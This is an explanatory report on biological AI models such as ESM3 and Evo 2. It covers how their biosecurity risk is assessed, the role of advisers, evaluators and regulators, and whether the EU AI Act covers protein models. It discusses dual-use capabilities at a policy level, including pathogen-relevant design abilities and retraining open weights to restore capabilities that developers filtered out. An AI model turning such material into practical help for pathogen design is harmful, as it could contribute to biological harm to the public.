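# Expert advisory bodies and the assessment of biological and other specialised AI models

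## Biological AI models and the bodies that judge them

A biological AI model is a machine-learning model trained mainly on biological data, such as protein or DNA sequences, to predict or design biological molecules or systems. Researchers use such models to search for drugs, interpret mutations in patients and engineer enzymes. Some models might also help a person design a more dangerous virus or toxin, so governments have to decide which ones need control, and of what kind. Making that decision requires knowledge of virology and protein chemistry as much as computing, and few people know all three well. Governments therefore turn to outside experts for advice, and in some countries to separate organisations that test models.

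Biological AI models are one type of specialised model, which developers build for tasks in one field. The large language models (LLMs) behind chatbots are general-purpose, so the same model can draft letters, write software and answer questions about biology.

### What the models take in and put out

A protein is a chain of amino acids whose order shapes how the chain folds, and the fold affects what the protein does. ESM3 is a protein model that handles sequence, structure and function together. Its developer, EvolutionaryScale, reports in *ESM3* that it converted all three into strings of symbols, hid some of the symbols for each protein, and trained the model to fill the gaps. To design a new protein, a user specifies what they have already decided, such as the position of a few atoms or a keyword for the function, and the model fills in the rest step by step.

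EvolutionaryScale tried this on green fluorescent protein, the molecule that makes some jellyfish glow. The team gave ESM3 the structure of a few amino acids from the protein's core and tested 96 of the resulting designs in the laboratory. One that glowed differed greatly from any known natural protein, but it was 50 times dimmer than the natural ones. A second batch of 96, designed from that dim protein, included one about as bright as natural fluorescent proteins, although it differs from its closest natural relative at 96 of its 229 amino acid positions.

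Evo 2 is a genome model, which means it works on DNA. The Arc Institute, a nonprofit research organisation, built it with the chip company NVIDIA and researchers from several universities. According to Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code for all domains* (2025), the model was trained on over 9.3 trillion nucleotides, the letters of the genetic code, from more than 128,000 genomes. It can process a million letters at once and estimates how likely a DNA sequence is. Researchers can compare a gene's score before and after a mutation. A sharp drop suggests that the mutation is harmful, because such changes have rarely survived evolution. Arc Institute reports that Evo 2 was over 90% accurate at separating harmless from potentially harmful mutations in BRCA1, a gene linked to breast cancer.

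Genome models can also write DNA. *Semantic design of functional de novo genes from a genomic language model* describes an "autocomplete" test in which researchers gave earlier versions of Evo part of a well-known microbial gene and let the model continue it. Brixi, Durrant and colleagues went much further in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, generating complete mitochondrial genomes, minimal bacterial genomes and whole yeast chromosomes. These are sequences in a file, and only laboratory work can show whether they function in a cell.

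AlphaFold 3, from Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs, predicts the structures of molecules. The user enters the sequences of proteins, DNA or RNA, along with a text code for any small molecule, and receives the predicted 3D position of each atom with confidence scores. Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024) explain in *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* that the model starts with random positions and removes the noise in repeated steps. This method can produce a plausible shape for a part of a protein that has no fixed shape. The developers reduced this fault with extra training examples, but users still need the confidence scores and enough biochemistry to interpret them.

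A layperson can use a chatbot that answers biology questions, which has learned mostly from text that people wrote and returns text such as an explanation, a literature summary or a laboratory protocol. A biological AI model usually returns a sequence, a structure or a score, which means little to anyone without training. In *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, a 2024 analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Halstead judged that novices were unlikely to use such tools successfully, since they would need both scientific knowledge and programming skill. He expected general-purpose systems to lower that barrier in time by operating the tools for users.

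General-purpose models have since also become harder to distinguish from specialised biological ones. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reports that the company's general-purpose models can design new proteins using only reasoning and ordinary code, and that they performed about as well as specialised models or better on most computational tasks. These are a developer's claims about its own products. The models remained weak at predicting complete protein structures, and specialised models still helped supply sequences and select candidates for the laboratory tests. Even so, an authority that monitored only specialised models would now miss some of the relevant biological capabilities.

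### How many models there are, and who builds them

The research organisation Epoch AI has catalogued 1,196 AI models in biology that appeared after September 2024. Its staff searched academic databases, found about 34,000 candidate papers, and used language models to sift them and extract details. They annotated only the 72 most notable models by hand. The total includes frontier LLMs (the most capable general-purpose models) and research agents (programs that plan or carry out research tasks), which fall outside the definition of biological AI models given above. It also omits most models that drug and biotechnology companies build for their own use.

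About half of the models in the catalogue are for engineering proteins or designing small molecules, the kind of compound found in most pills. Another 13% are tools for genetic modification. Models in a smaller category predict the properties of pathogens, such as how easily a virus spreads or which drugs it resists. Epoch AI singles out this category as particularly relevant to biosecurity.

The United States and China together account for most of the models. The United Kingdom, Canada, Germany and Switzerland follow with far fewer, and other countries have a handful each. Universities build the large majority, although companies are far more prominent among the 72 notable models. Of the models whose organisations Epoch AI could identify, 29% came from international collaborations. Halstead saw this kind of dispersion as a problem for governments, because hundreds of research groups in many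 jurisdictions will find it harder to agree on common practices than a few large technology companies would, and a developer who dislikes one country's rules may move to another.

Roughly one in five of the models is an existing model trained further for a narrower task, and 58 of these build on one family, ESM-2, the predecessor of ESM3. A judgement about a widely used base model is therefore relevant to dozens of later ones.

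Few of the developers report their own assessment of risk. Epoch AI found a documented risk assessment before release for 2.5% of the models, or about 30. Frontier LLMs account for 60% of those, which leaves around a dozen among all the other models. The figure is a minimum, because a research group may have consulted somebody without recording it. But for most of these models, an official who wants to check the developer's reasoning will find no record of it.

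### Dual use, computation, and the step from capability to risk

Biological AI models are dual-use, meaning the same model can help or harm. In *Examining Biosecurity at the Intersection of AI and Biology*, testimony to a US congressional subcommittee, Pannu (2025) gave the example of a model that designs harmless viral shells to carry gene therapy into a patient's cells. Someone could use the same model to design a virus that evades the immunity a vaccine provides. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used the models Evo 1 and Evo 2 to compose whole genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria, and that 16 of the designs became working viruses that killed *E. coli*. News coverage noted both the promise and the risk, as in the headline of McPhillips (2026), *AI creates 16 new viruses from scratch, showing promise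 and drawing warnings*. These phages attack bacteria, not people, but specialists took note because the method had produced a complete, functioning viral genome.

Regulators have often used the amount of computation that went into training as a simple way to pick out the general-purpose models that deserve attention. They measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. EvolutionaryScale reports that it trained the largest version of ESM3 with over 10^24 FLOP. Among the models in Epoch AI's catalogue for which it found figures, training computation ranged from 10^17 FLOP, about a day of computation on one graphics chip, to 10^24 FLOP. The largest training runs for biology-specific models were still about a hundred times smaller than those for frontier models.

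The measure works fairly well for chatbots, because more computation has reliably meant more ability. Halstead called it an open question whether this also holds for biological models, which differ so much from one another. Epoch AI's later work supports his doubt, since progress in biological models seems to depend more on the amount and quality of data than on computation. This may be even more true of the abilities that matter for misuse, so a small model trained on the right virus data could deserve more scrutiny than a huge one trained without it.

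Discussions of what a model can do often confuse capability, uplift and risk. Capability is what the model can do in tests. Uplift is how much better people perform a task with the model than with the best alternative available to them. Suppose that trained biologists solve a design problem in 60 of 100 attempts with a new model, and in 55 with the tools they already had. The model's capability is considerable, and its uplift is five percentage points. Risk is the likelihood and scale of actual harm. It depends on much besides the model, such as who can get access to it, whether any of them wants to cause harm, whether they could build the design in a laboratory, and how well vaccines and public health services would limit the harm. Some risk also exists without AI. Halstead estimated that thousands of people could already make viruses from scratch without it.

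The main worry about chatbots is that they could let more people carry out attacks that experts already know how to carry out. Biological AI models might instead let people who are already skilled make something worse than anything nature or earlier science has produced, which specialists call raising the ceiling of harm. Pannu told the subcommittee that this second danger had received much less attention, but she also stressed that current models have significant performance limits and that only a narrow set of advanced models warrants oversight.

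### Adviser, evaluator and regulator

Three kinds of body take part in judging a model. Advisers give opinions, evaluators run tests and report the results, and regulators can impose binding requirements on the provider, which is the person or organisation that develops the model and places it on the market.

A hypothetical case shows the division of labour. A small company is about to publish a model that designs proteins to bind to any target the user names. The company plans to let anyone download the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model.

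An advisory body reads the company's technical paper and asks what went into the training data. Its toxicologist notices that the data include a large collection of toxins. Its machine-learning specialist doubts that the company's safeguards would still work once users can retrain the model. The majority recommends that the company hold back the weights until somebody has tested the model, though the company is free to ignore the body's advice. One member dissents, arguing that an older public model can already do much the same.

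An evaluation body can settle the dissenter's point. Its staff give the new model and the older one the same 50 design tasks, using harmless proteins in place of dangerous ones, and report that the new model succeeds on 31 and the older one on 28. They have no power to decide whether three extra successes justify a delay. Unless a law gives them access, they also need the company's consent to run the test.

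The regulator must first establish whether the law covers the model. If the model is not covered, the regulator can only ask the company to delay the release. If it is covered, the regulator may demand documents, require safeguards, postpone the release or impose a fine, depending on that law. It will have to give reasons that a court would accept if the company challenged the decision, and it will look for them in the advisers' opinion and the evaluators' figures.

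Actual institutions match these roles unevenly. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is an evaluator that works with the leading AI companies to test LLMs for uplift in biological threats. When Pannu testified in December 2025, federal law did not require the companies to report their results to CAISI, and biological AI models had not received the same testing. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, where Pannu is a senior scholar, acts as an adviser without a formal appointment. Center for Health Security's *AIxBio* lists among the center's work a December 2024 reply to an official request for information on the safety of chemical and biological AI models. In the European Union, the AI Office, a department of the European Commission, is the regulator for general-purpose models, and a Scientific Panel of independent experts advises it.

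According to Hindustan Times, the United Kingdom's new AI Biosecurity Lab is meant both to speed up medical research with AI and to keep AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The government is providing £100 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic have made commitments of up to £200 million. It is fair to ask how far such a lab could act as an independent check on those two companies.

### Why a regulator needs outside specialists

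A regulator could in principle hire its own biologists. Pannu urged Congress to give CAISI the authority and staff to define which capabilities of biological models should cause concern, and wanted CAISI to revisit the list at least every six months. Such staff would help, but the field runs from protein folding to the behaviour of whole cells, and a specialist in one part may know little more than a layperson about another. If a regulator has to assess a worrying virus model one year and a toxin model the next, it can bring in the right expert for each more easily than it can employ both permanently.

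Expert bodies are also needed because the rules are not settled. Pannu told the subcommittee that specialists share no comprehensive understanding of which capabilities pose serious biosecurity risks, how to evaluate them, or what developers should do about them. Nobody has yet written a checklist that an official could use to inspect a genome model, so someone has to exercise judgement. That includes deciding which tests are too dangerous to run, because a successful test might itself produce the design for a new pathogen.

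Evo 2 shows what an official without such help could miss. Its developers left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of the training data, and Brixi and colleagues found that the model's scores bore no relation to how well proteins from human viruses function. But the developers also made the model fully open, including its parameters and training code, according to *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026). Epoch AI warns that when weights are public, users can train a model further on the missing kind of data and recover the ability. Officials would need to ask someone who has trained such models how much data and skill that would take for a given virus family.

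The people who can assess biological AI models often build such models themselves. The Evo 2 team got help with responsible development from the laboratory of Tina Hernandez-Boussard, a Stanford professor of medicine who is also one of the model's authors. This arrangement is sensible for a developer, but a regulator that wants a second opinion on Evo 2 needs people with similar knowledge and no stake in the release, and they may be hard to find in a field this small.

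## How the risk of a biological model is assessed

Developers and governments have no common procedure for assessing a biological AI model. Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues outlined one in *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* (PLOS Computational Biology, 2025). Under their scheme, assessors first decide which harms matter most and which capabilities would help someone cause them. They then test the model for those capabilities without making anything dangerous, compare the results with a threshold they set in advance, and decide what safeguards the model needs.

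When the article appeared, no outside party had published a biosecurity assessment of a model trained on biological sequences or structures. More than 100 people, many of them academic developers of such models, had signed a voluntary commitment to evaluate their systems before release, but it did not define the dangerous capabilities to look for.

### Harms and capabilities of concern

Assessors cannot test a biological model for every possible harm, so Pannu and colleagues would start with pandemic-scale harms to people, animals or plants. A transmissible pathogen can keep spreading long after its release, whereas a toxin can kill many people but does not pass from person to person. These priorities differ from those of traditional biosafety practice, which gives more attention to common but less serious accidents. A protein model whose training data include many toxins would therefore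 be a fairly low priority, even if a toxicologist had good reason to worry about it.

The assessors next identify "capabilities of concern", which are capabilities that would make the chosen harms easier to cause. Governments have often controlled dangerous biology through lists of named pathogens, which are easy to follow because a laboratory either holds a listed organism or does not. Pannu and colleagues think lists are poorly suited to AI models, because modern biotechnology often uses parts of one organism to give another a new trait, and the result may not be on any list. Officials who have checked every listed pathogen may also stop looking for new dangers. Pannu and colleagues would keep the lists for controlling physical samples and exports.

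*Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* starts from US policy on dual-use research, which describes the experimental outcomes that call for a review. Its table pairs 13 such outcomes with AI capabilities. For example, it pairs making a pathogen spread more easily with the ability to design or predict the changes that would have this effect. Other entries concern more severe disease, resistance to treatment, and escape from immunity or from diagnostic tests. Four of the 13 apply to pathogens that could cause a pandemic, and the paper proposes that assessors begin with those. Several entries also mention laboratory methods that produce large amounts of data on dangerous traits, because developers could later train a model on the data.

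In 2025 researchers had fully demonstrated only one of the table's examples, the design of virus variants that evade existing immunity, although work on several others was under way. Somebody therefore has to keep the table up to date, which requires following the laboratory work as well as the computing.

The capabilities are also dual-use. In an example from *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology*, the ability that lets a model design antibodies against influenza could also help someone make a virus bind more tightly to human cells.

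### Tests that stand in for the dangerous ones

A genome model does not answer questions as a chatbot does, so an assessor has to set it computational tasks in its own format. The developers of Evo 2 tested what it had learned about human viruses with ProteinGym, an existing benchmark that compares a model's predictions with laboratory measurements of how mutations affect proteins. They found that it had learned very little. Nobody had to make a new virus for the test, because other laboratories had already taken the measurements.

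A model's ability to design sequences is much harder to test than its ability to make predictions, because researchers usually have to build a new sequence to find out whether it works. The teams that designed bacteriophage genomes with Evo had to make the phages before they knew which ones worked. If a model designed a more transmissible human virus, building it to test the model would create the virus that the assessment was meant to prevent, and a laboratory accident could then cause harm without any attacker.

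For this reason, the US government has asked for "peaceful proxy" evaluations, which test a model on a safer task that calls on the same skill. Pannu and colleagues describe an ideal proxy as one that measures the capability accurately while keeping the risk of an accident as low as possible. In practice, an assessor has to trade accuracy against safety. A protein from a harmless microbe is safe to work with, but a model's skill with it may depend on how many similar proteins were in the training data. The model might do well on the harmless protein and fail on a viral one because its training data included few viral proteins. The reverse could happen with a model trained mainly on viruses. Someone who knows both groups of proteins has to judge whether the skill carries over, and cannot confirm that judgement without doing the dangerous experiment.

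Small tests can mislead for the simpler reason of chance. Take again the invented evaluation in which a new model solved 31 of 50 harmless design tasks and an older public model solved 28. The gap is six percentage points. If we treat the tasks as independent trials, the standard error of that gap is

√(0.62 × 0.38 / 50 + 0.56 × 0.44 / 50) ≈ 0.098,

or about ten percentage points. The 95% confidence interval then runs from roughly 13 points in the older model's favour to 25 points in the newer one's. The result is compatible with no difference at all, and also with a difference that would worry anyone. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of six points, the evaluators would need about a thousand tasks for each model. That may be feasible on a computer, but it would be very expensive if a laboratory had to build and check every design.

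### Safeguards and access to the weights

Assessors look at who can get the model and what the developer has done to limit misuse, because a model that ten vetted laboratories can use poses a different risk from the same model on a public website. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body of the large AI companies, covers restricted access, licensing, programmes for trusted users and the filtering of training data. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit security organisation, has proposed a framework for managed access in which developers sort their tools by risk, offer tiers of access, and check that users are who they claim to be and have a legitimate purpose.

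All of this works best when the developer keeps the weights on its own servers, where it can refuse a user or withdraw the model. But most biological AI tools are open-weight, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science to which about 100 experts contributed. *Biological risk and the AI capability shift* (2026), a commentary on that review, reports that only 3% of 375 biological tools have any safeguards.

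Developers who intend to publish the weights can leave dangerous data out of training, or try to remove what the model has learned from it afterwards. Evo 2's poor results on human viruses show that leaving data out has some effect.

It is much less clear that the effect lasts once anyone can retrain the model. In *Prioritizing High-Consequence Biological Capabilities in Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues described an earlier open genome model whose developers had taken the same precaution. Within a few weeks, other scientists had trained it further on virus data. Pannu and colleagues concluded that the precaution had done little to reduce real-world risk. In July 2026 the Frontier Model Forum was still concerned that users might restore capabilities that developers had filtered out.

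The 2024 case concerned one open model and data that anyone could obtain. Excluding data should work better if the developer does not release the weights, or if the missing data are scarce. But a model trained without data on human viruses is of little use to people who design vaccines against them. When a developer reports excluding virus data, an assessor should therefore ask what else the developer did, and whether the added safety justified the lost benefits.

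If exclusion fails because the data are easy to get, governments could control access to them. An article in *Science* in February 2026 proposed Biosecurity Data Levels, modelled on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for pathogens. Most biological data would remain open. The higher levels would set stricter conditions for the small share of data most likely to give an AI model a dangerous capability.

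The proposal makes sense because a shortage of data limits the models. Researchers have plenty of genetic sequences, but Pannu and colleagues noted that functional data, which record what a sequence does, are scarce. A laboratory that measured how a large number of mutations affect the spread of a virus would produce functional data, and a funder could set conditions on access before the laboratory published anything. Such controls can do little about data that are already public. They also require somebody to decide which level a new dataset belongs to, perhaps before anyone has trained a model on it. Experts would then have to predict what a future model could learn, which is harder than testing an existing model.

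### The Global Risk Index

Careful assessment takes specialists' time, and there are more than a thousand models. The Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools is a way to decide which to examine first. The research organisation RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, produced it in 2025. According to *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026), the team defined eight categories of tool, ranging from protein engineering and the design of viral vectors (modified viruses that carry genes into cells) to the automation of experiments. The team found 1,131 tools across these categories and narrowed them down to 57 at the frontier of the field.

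The team then scored each of the 57 tools on its misuse-relevant capability (what it could contribute to a harmful project) and on its maturity and availability (whether it is ready for use and whether an outsider could obtain it). A very capable prototype that never leaves its laboratory may therefore be less urgent than a weaker tool that anyone can download. The team combined the scores into one figure for each tool, which requires deciding how much availability should count compared with capability.

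RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* reports that 13 of the 57 tools were rated "Red" (high concern) and 15 "Amber" (needing case-by-case follow-up). The remaining 29 needed no immediate action. Several of the Red tools can predict mutations that might help a pandemic pathogen evade immunity. Eight of the 13 Red tools (61.5%) were fully open source, according to *Biological risk and the AI capability shift*. Zakaria adds that the 57 tools came from 24 countries and that most had appeared in the 18 months before the research, so a rating can go out of date quickly.

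The figure of 13 in 57, or 23%, applies only to tools that the team picked because they were advanced. The team did not score the other 1,074, and the index gives no rate for biological tools in general. A Red rating does not come from an experiment. Zakaria presents the index as a way to help choose tools for deeper assessment, which could include running them.

The index does not name the 57 tools. In *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard*, a paper from a biosecurity hackathon, Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues (2026) interpret this as a deliberate choice to avoid spreading hazardous information. Their inference is plausible, since a public ranking of the tools most useful for misuse would save an attacker some work. It also fits RAND's plans for a successor, the Risk Index Observatory, which will publish summaries but share its detailed assessments only with trusted governments.

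Because the names are withheld, outside scientists do not know how RAND rated a particular tool and cannot object if they think the rating is too high. Manlangit and colleagues wanted to study how the United States and the United Kingdom govern the tools in the index, but had to assemble a substitute list of protein-engineering models from Epoch AI's data. Some companies that develop general-purpose models have likewise told researchers that they keep their biosecurity evaluations private because the content could itself be dangerous. Pannu and colleagues suggest that governments build a secure system in which developers can share evaluations with one another and with officials. Advisers with access to this system could check work that the public cannot see.

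RAND also plans a calculator that will estimate a model's risk and suggest safeguards after developers enter the model's features and their release plans. It will not serve as a safety certificate. For a university group with no biosecurity specialist, even a rough estimate might be better than no assessment.

### What a test result can establish

Evaluators in different countries have developed their methods with little technical contact, and may report seemingly conflicting results for the same model. In 2026 NTI and Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation based in Beijing, set up a working group to deal with this. NTI says the group will bring together experts from organisations in China, the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States that develop or run biological evaluations. The group will issue voluntary guidance and will not test or certify individual models. Members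 may discuss only information that is already public.

NTI's *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice* distinguishes kinds of study that people often confuse. Capability evaluations measure how well a model, or a system built around it, performs set tasks. Safeguard evaluations check whether controls block harmful help under stated conditions. Even if the controls work, the underlying model may still be able to give that help, which matters a great deal if somebody later obtains the weights. Uplift studies, best known from trials with chatbots, compare people who have the AI with people who do not, and the results depend on who took part and what other resources they had. NTI states that none of these studies measures biological risk directly.

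A low score is especially easy to overinterpret, because it can help rule out a capability only if the test was sensitive to that capability and the testers got the best performance they could from the system. NTI gives the example of a setting that controls how much a model reasons before it answers. Changing it from "max" to "high" can alter the score, and evaluators do not always report which one they used. For a biological model, the relevant test conditions might include which data the testers gave it and how many designs they allowed it to produce. Two laboratories could differ on these points and publish scores that are not comparable.

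Evaluators also have to decide whether to test a biological model alone or with an AI agent that can operate it. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents based on language models can carry out the first steps of working with specialised biological tools. It warns that this could lower the expertise a person needs and recommends targeted tests of what agents can design. An assessor who tested a model alone and assumed an expert user might have to repeat the assessment when a capable agent can operate the model.

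To judge the risk a capability poses, an assessor needs a threat model, which is an account of who might cause harm, in what setting and by what route. NTI asks for evidence that the AI would remove or weaken a bottleneck on that route, or make the resulting harm worse. For example, a better design tool changes very little for a group that has a good design and nobody who can do the laboratory work, but it could change a lot for a skilled team that has a laboratory and lacks a design. The risk implied by a test score therefore depends on who uses the model, so the assessor has to know something about both those people and the laboratory work.

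Some researchers go further and quantify the whole route from intent to harm. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* combines case studies of past bioterrorism, comparisons with events in other fields, a forecasting survey and interviews with experts. The results are used in a six-parameter model that starts with the number of actors who have the resources and the intent, continues with their rates of technical and operational success, and ends with the chance of an epidemic and the number of deaths.

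Suppose one estimates risk by multiplying the stages together, and an AI model raises the success rate at one stage from 10% to 15%. Expected harm rises by half if nothing else changes. But if one expert believes that five groups in the world have the means and the intent, and another believes that there are 50, their estimates differ by a factor of ten before either considers the AI model. Better tests would narrow the uncertainty about the success rate but would not settle the disagreement about the number of groups, which is a question for people who study terrorism.

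Pannu and colleagues want developers to decide in advance how large an increase in capability is unacceptable and what they will do if a model reaches it. Once a company has paid for a model, it has an interest in finding the results acceptable. The examples they could cite in 2025 came from companies that make general-purpose models. By their account, Anthropic had set its threshold at a 25% increase in accuracy over using Google alone on advanced questions relevant to bioweapons, and had not disclosed the questions. Without the questions, outsiders could not judge whether 25% was a sensible threshold.

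### Disagreement about the evidence

Sceptics have good grounds to criticise the quality of the research. In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), Peppin and colleagues reviewed studies of two possible dangers: language models that supply information and plans, and biological tools that help create new biological agents. They found that the field was young and its studies were often speculative or weak in method and transparency. They argued that a claim that AI raises biological risk needs a sound theory of how the harm would occur and a robust way to test it. They concluded from the available literature that the models of the time did not pose an immediate risk.

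Later reviews support much of the criticism. The October update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* described the evidence as limited and contested, with many studies lacking peer review or independent replication. The 2026 edition still found substantial uncertainty about how much AI raises biological and chemical risks overall. Peppin and colleagues' conclusion about the models themselves is more out of date, because it predates both the AI-designed phages and the general-purpose models that can design proteins. Neither development shows that anyone could use AI to start a pandemic, but a regulator should not rely on a judgement from 2024 to assess a model from 2026.

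Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, agree with Peppin and colleagues that the tests are poor. Peppin and colleagues conclude that an alarming claim without a good test is worth little. Brent and McKelvey draw nearly the opposite conclusion, that a reassuring result from a weak test is worth little, because flawed assessments and inadequate benchmarks may give people a false sense of security. Both points are correct, so officials still have to decide what to do until better tests exist.

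How cautious a regulator should be depends partly on which mistake would be harder to undo. Restricting a harmless model slows useful research, but the regulator can lift the restriction later, whereas nobody can recall released weights that turn out to be dangerous. This is a reason for more caution with open models than with hosted ones, at least for the few that have a capability of concern. It does not justify broad restrictions, because the harm to medicine would grow with every harmless model that the rules covered. Pannu and colleagues, who favour evaluation before release, likewise want narrow measures that let beneficial research go ahead.

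It is possible to accept the sceptics' view of present models and still want to act before the next ones appear. A RAND report from August 2026 combines some of the sceptics' caution with a call for stronger controls. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) describes the report's nine measures, which include protection for some of the biological tools and datasets behind recent medical advances. The lead author told Axios that AI had not yet crossed the most dangerous thresholds, and that open-source tools and data were the greater concern.

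NTI's working group plans an exercise that may help advisers see why they disagree. Participants will all apply the same finding, real or hypothetical, to decisions about safeguards and release. The organisers will then look at whether the answers differ because people interpret the evidence differently, assume different attackers and conditions of use, or work for organisations with different risk thresholds. More research could settle a dispute about the evidence, but not one between two experts who agree on the likely danger and differ on how much of it is acceptable in return for faster drug discovery. A regulator has no reason to defer to a virologist on that trade-off.

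## When a biological model falls under the rules for general-purpose AI

A convincing assessment that a biological model is dangerous may still have no legal effect, because the law may not cover the model. The European Union's AI Act has rules for general-purpose AI models but none specifically for biological models. The Scientific Panel's formal warnings to the AI Office, called qualified alerts, also concern general-purpose models. The panel's power to act on a protein or genome model therefore depends on what "general-purpose" means.

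### The definition and its thresholds

Under Article 3(63) of the Act, a general-purpose AI model displays "significant generality", competently performs "a wide range of distinct tasks", and can be built into many different applications. The definition applies whether the provider sells the model or gives it away.

The Act does not define generality, but its recitals, the introductory passages that courts use to interpret a law, give some guidance. Under recital 98, a model should count as general if it has at least a billion parameters and was trained on a large amount of data by self-supervision. In self-supervision, a model learns by predicting parts of the data, as ESM3 did with its hidden symbols. Recital 99 gives large generative models as the typical example, because they can produce text, audio, images or video for many purposes.

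The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) turn this into a test that developers can apply themselves. A model should count as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. That is roughly the compute needed to train a billion-parameter model on a large dataset. The Commission chose language because models can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and in its view no other type of output brings such a wide range of abilities.

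The Commission calls this criterion indicative, and its *General FAQ* describes it as "not an absolute rule". Exceptions run in both directions. A speech-transcription model trained with 10^24 FLOP meets the criterion because it generates text, but it is not general-purpose if transcription is all it does well. In exceptional cases, a model that does not meet the criterion can still qualify if it is general and handles a wide range of tasks. The Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, but only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

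There is no good evidence that the Commission revised its guidelines on general-purpose AI models in 2026. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's update, dates them to 18 July 2026 in one place and 28 April 2026 in another, but the criterion it describes is the 2025 one. The official download page, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), gives the date as 18 July 2025 and lists no later version. The compute threshold did change before publication, as the consultation draft had proposed 10^22 FLOP, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), another law firm's comparison.

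General-purpose models with systemic risk face stricter duties, and a model can enter this class in two ways. The usual way is to have "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model has them if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, though the provider may argue otherwise. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that experts and EU governments had asked for an update to this threshold, since tens of models would soon pass it, but that the Commission had not committed to one. If the Commission raised the threshold, biological models would be even further below it.

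The Commission can also designate a general-purpose model below 10^25 FLOP, on its own initiative or after a qualified alert, if the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent. It has to consider the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act, which include the number of parameters, the quality and size of the training data, the computation used, the types of input and output, benchmark results and the number of users. The annex gives biological sequences as an example of a type of input or output.

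### How ESM3 scores

The protein model ESM3 has become the standard test case. It comes in versions with 1.4 billion, 7 billion and 98 billion parameters. Anyone can download the smallest, ESM3-Open, while users access the larger ones through the developer's servers, which filter requests for safety.

The literature disagrees about which version used how much computation. Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026), in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, give 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP for the smallest. EvolutionaryScale reports a figure of that size for the largest. The Commission's guidelines contain a formula that can settle the matter, at least roughly. For many large language models, training computation is about 6 × P × D, where P is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens (the symbols the model trains on). Qureshi and colleagues put the training data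 at 771 billion tokens, so one pass through the data with the smallest version would take

6 × (1.4 × 10^9) × (771 × 10^9) ≈ 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP.

The small model would have had to go through the whole dataset about 165 times to reach 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP. The same formula gives 4.5 × 10^23 FLOP for one pass by the 98-billion-parameter version, which would need only two or three passes to reach that total. The published figure therefore almost certainly belongs to the largest model.

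| Test | ESM3-Open | Largest ESM3 |
|---|---|---|
| Training computation | about 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP (one pass) | about 10^24 FLOP |
| At least a billion parameters | yes | yes |
| More than 10^23 FLOP | probably not | yes |
| Generates language, or images or video from text | disputed | disputed |
| More than 10^25 FLOP | no | no |

This correction matters because Qureshi and colleagues build their case on ESM3-Open, the version that a malicious user could copy and run privately. It probably fails even the computation part of the Commission's test, and the version that clearly passes that part is behind the company's filters.

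In *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality*, Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025) warned that training computation could quickly become a poor proxy for risk as smaller specialised models improve, and asked the AI Office to reconsider the thresholds. Their paper had support from Amazon and Microsoft, among others. ESM3 illustrates their point, since the threshold does not depend on who can get the weights.

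### The argument that ESM3 is outside the rules

For the largest ESM3, which has enough computation, the argument for exclusion runs as follows:

1. Only a general-purpose AI model can become a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk.
2. The Commission expects a general-purpose model to generate language, or images or video from text.
3. ESM3 generates protein sequences, structures and descriptions of function, which are none of these.
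4. A model that fails the Commission's test can still qualify if it is exceptionally general, but ESM3 works only on proteins.
5. So ESM3 is not a general-purpose model, and the Commission cannot designate it as one with systemic risk.

The starting point is sound, and Melissa Hopkins, a lawyer at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, accepts it in *Biological AI Is Slipping Through Europe's AI Law* (2025), although she wants the Act to cover such models. Qureshi and colleagues stress that a model needs to meet only one of the conditions for systemic risk, but those conditions apply only to models that are already general-purpose. Annex XIII's reference to biological sequences shows that legislators had biology in mind. But the reference would fit a chatbot that can also read DNA just as well, so it does not establish that a model limited to sequences is general-purpose.

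Hopkins disputes the claim about language. The guidelines do not specify human language, and ESM3 processes and generates amino acid sequences in which different combinations carry different meanings. She notes that NVIDIA has described Evo 2 as using the "language of life". If the AI Office confirmed that biological languages count, the largest ESM3 model would meet both parts of the test.

This is the weaker of her two arguments. The Commission explained that it chose language because models can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and it plainly meant human communication. It does count computer code as text, which helps Hopkins somewhat, but people write and read code. Qureshi and colleagues also conclude that the guidelines mean human language. Their claim that ESM3 takes no human-language input at any stage is too strong, because they also describe users prompting it with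 keywords for a protein's function. But accepting keywords does not make ESM3 a chatbot, and the Commission's test depends mainly on a model's output.

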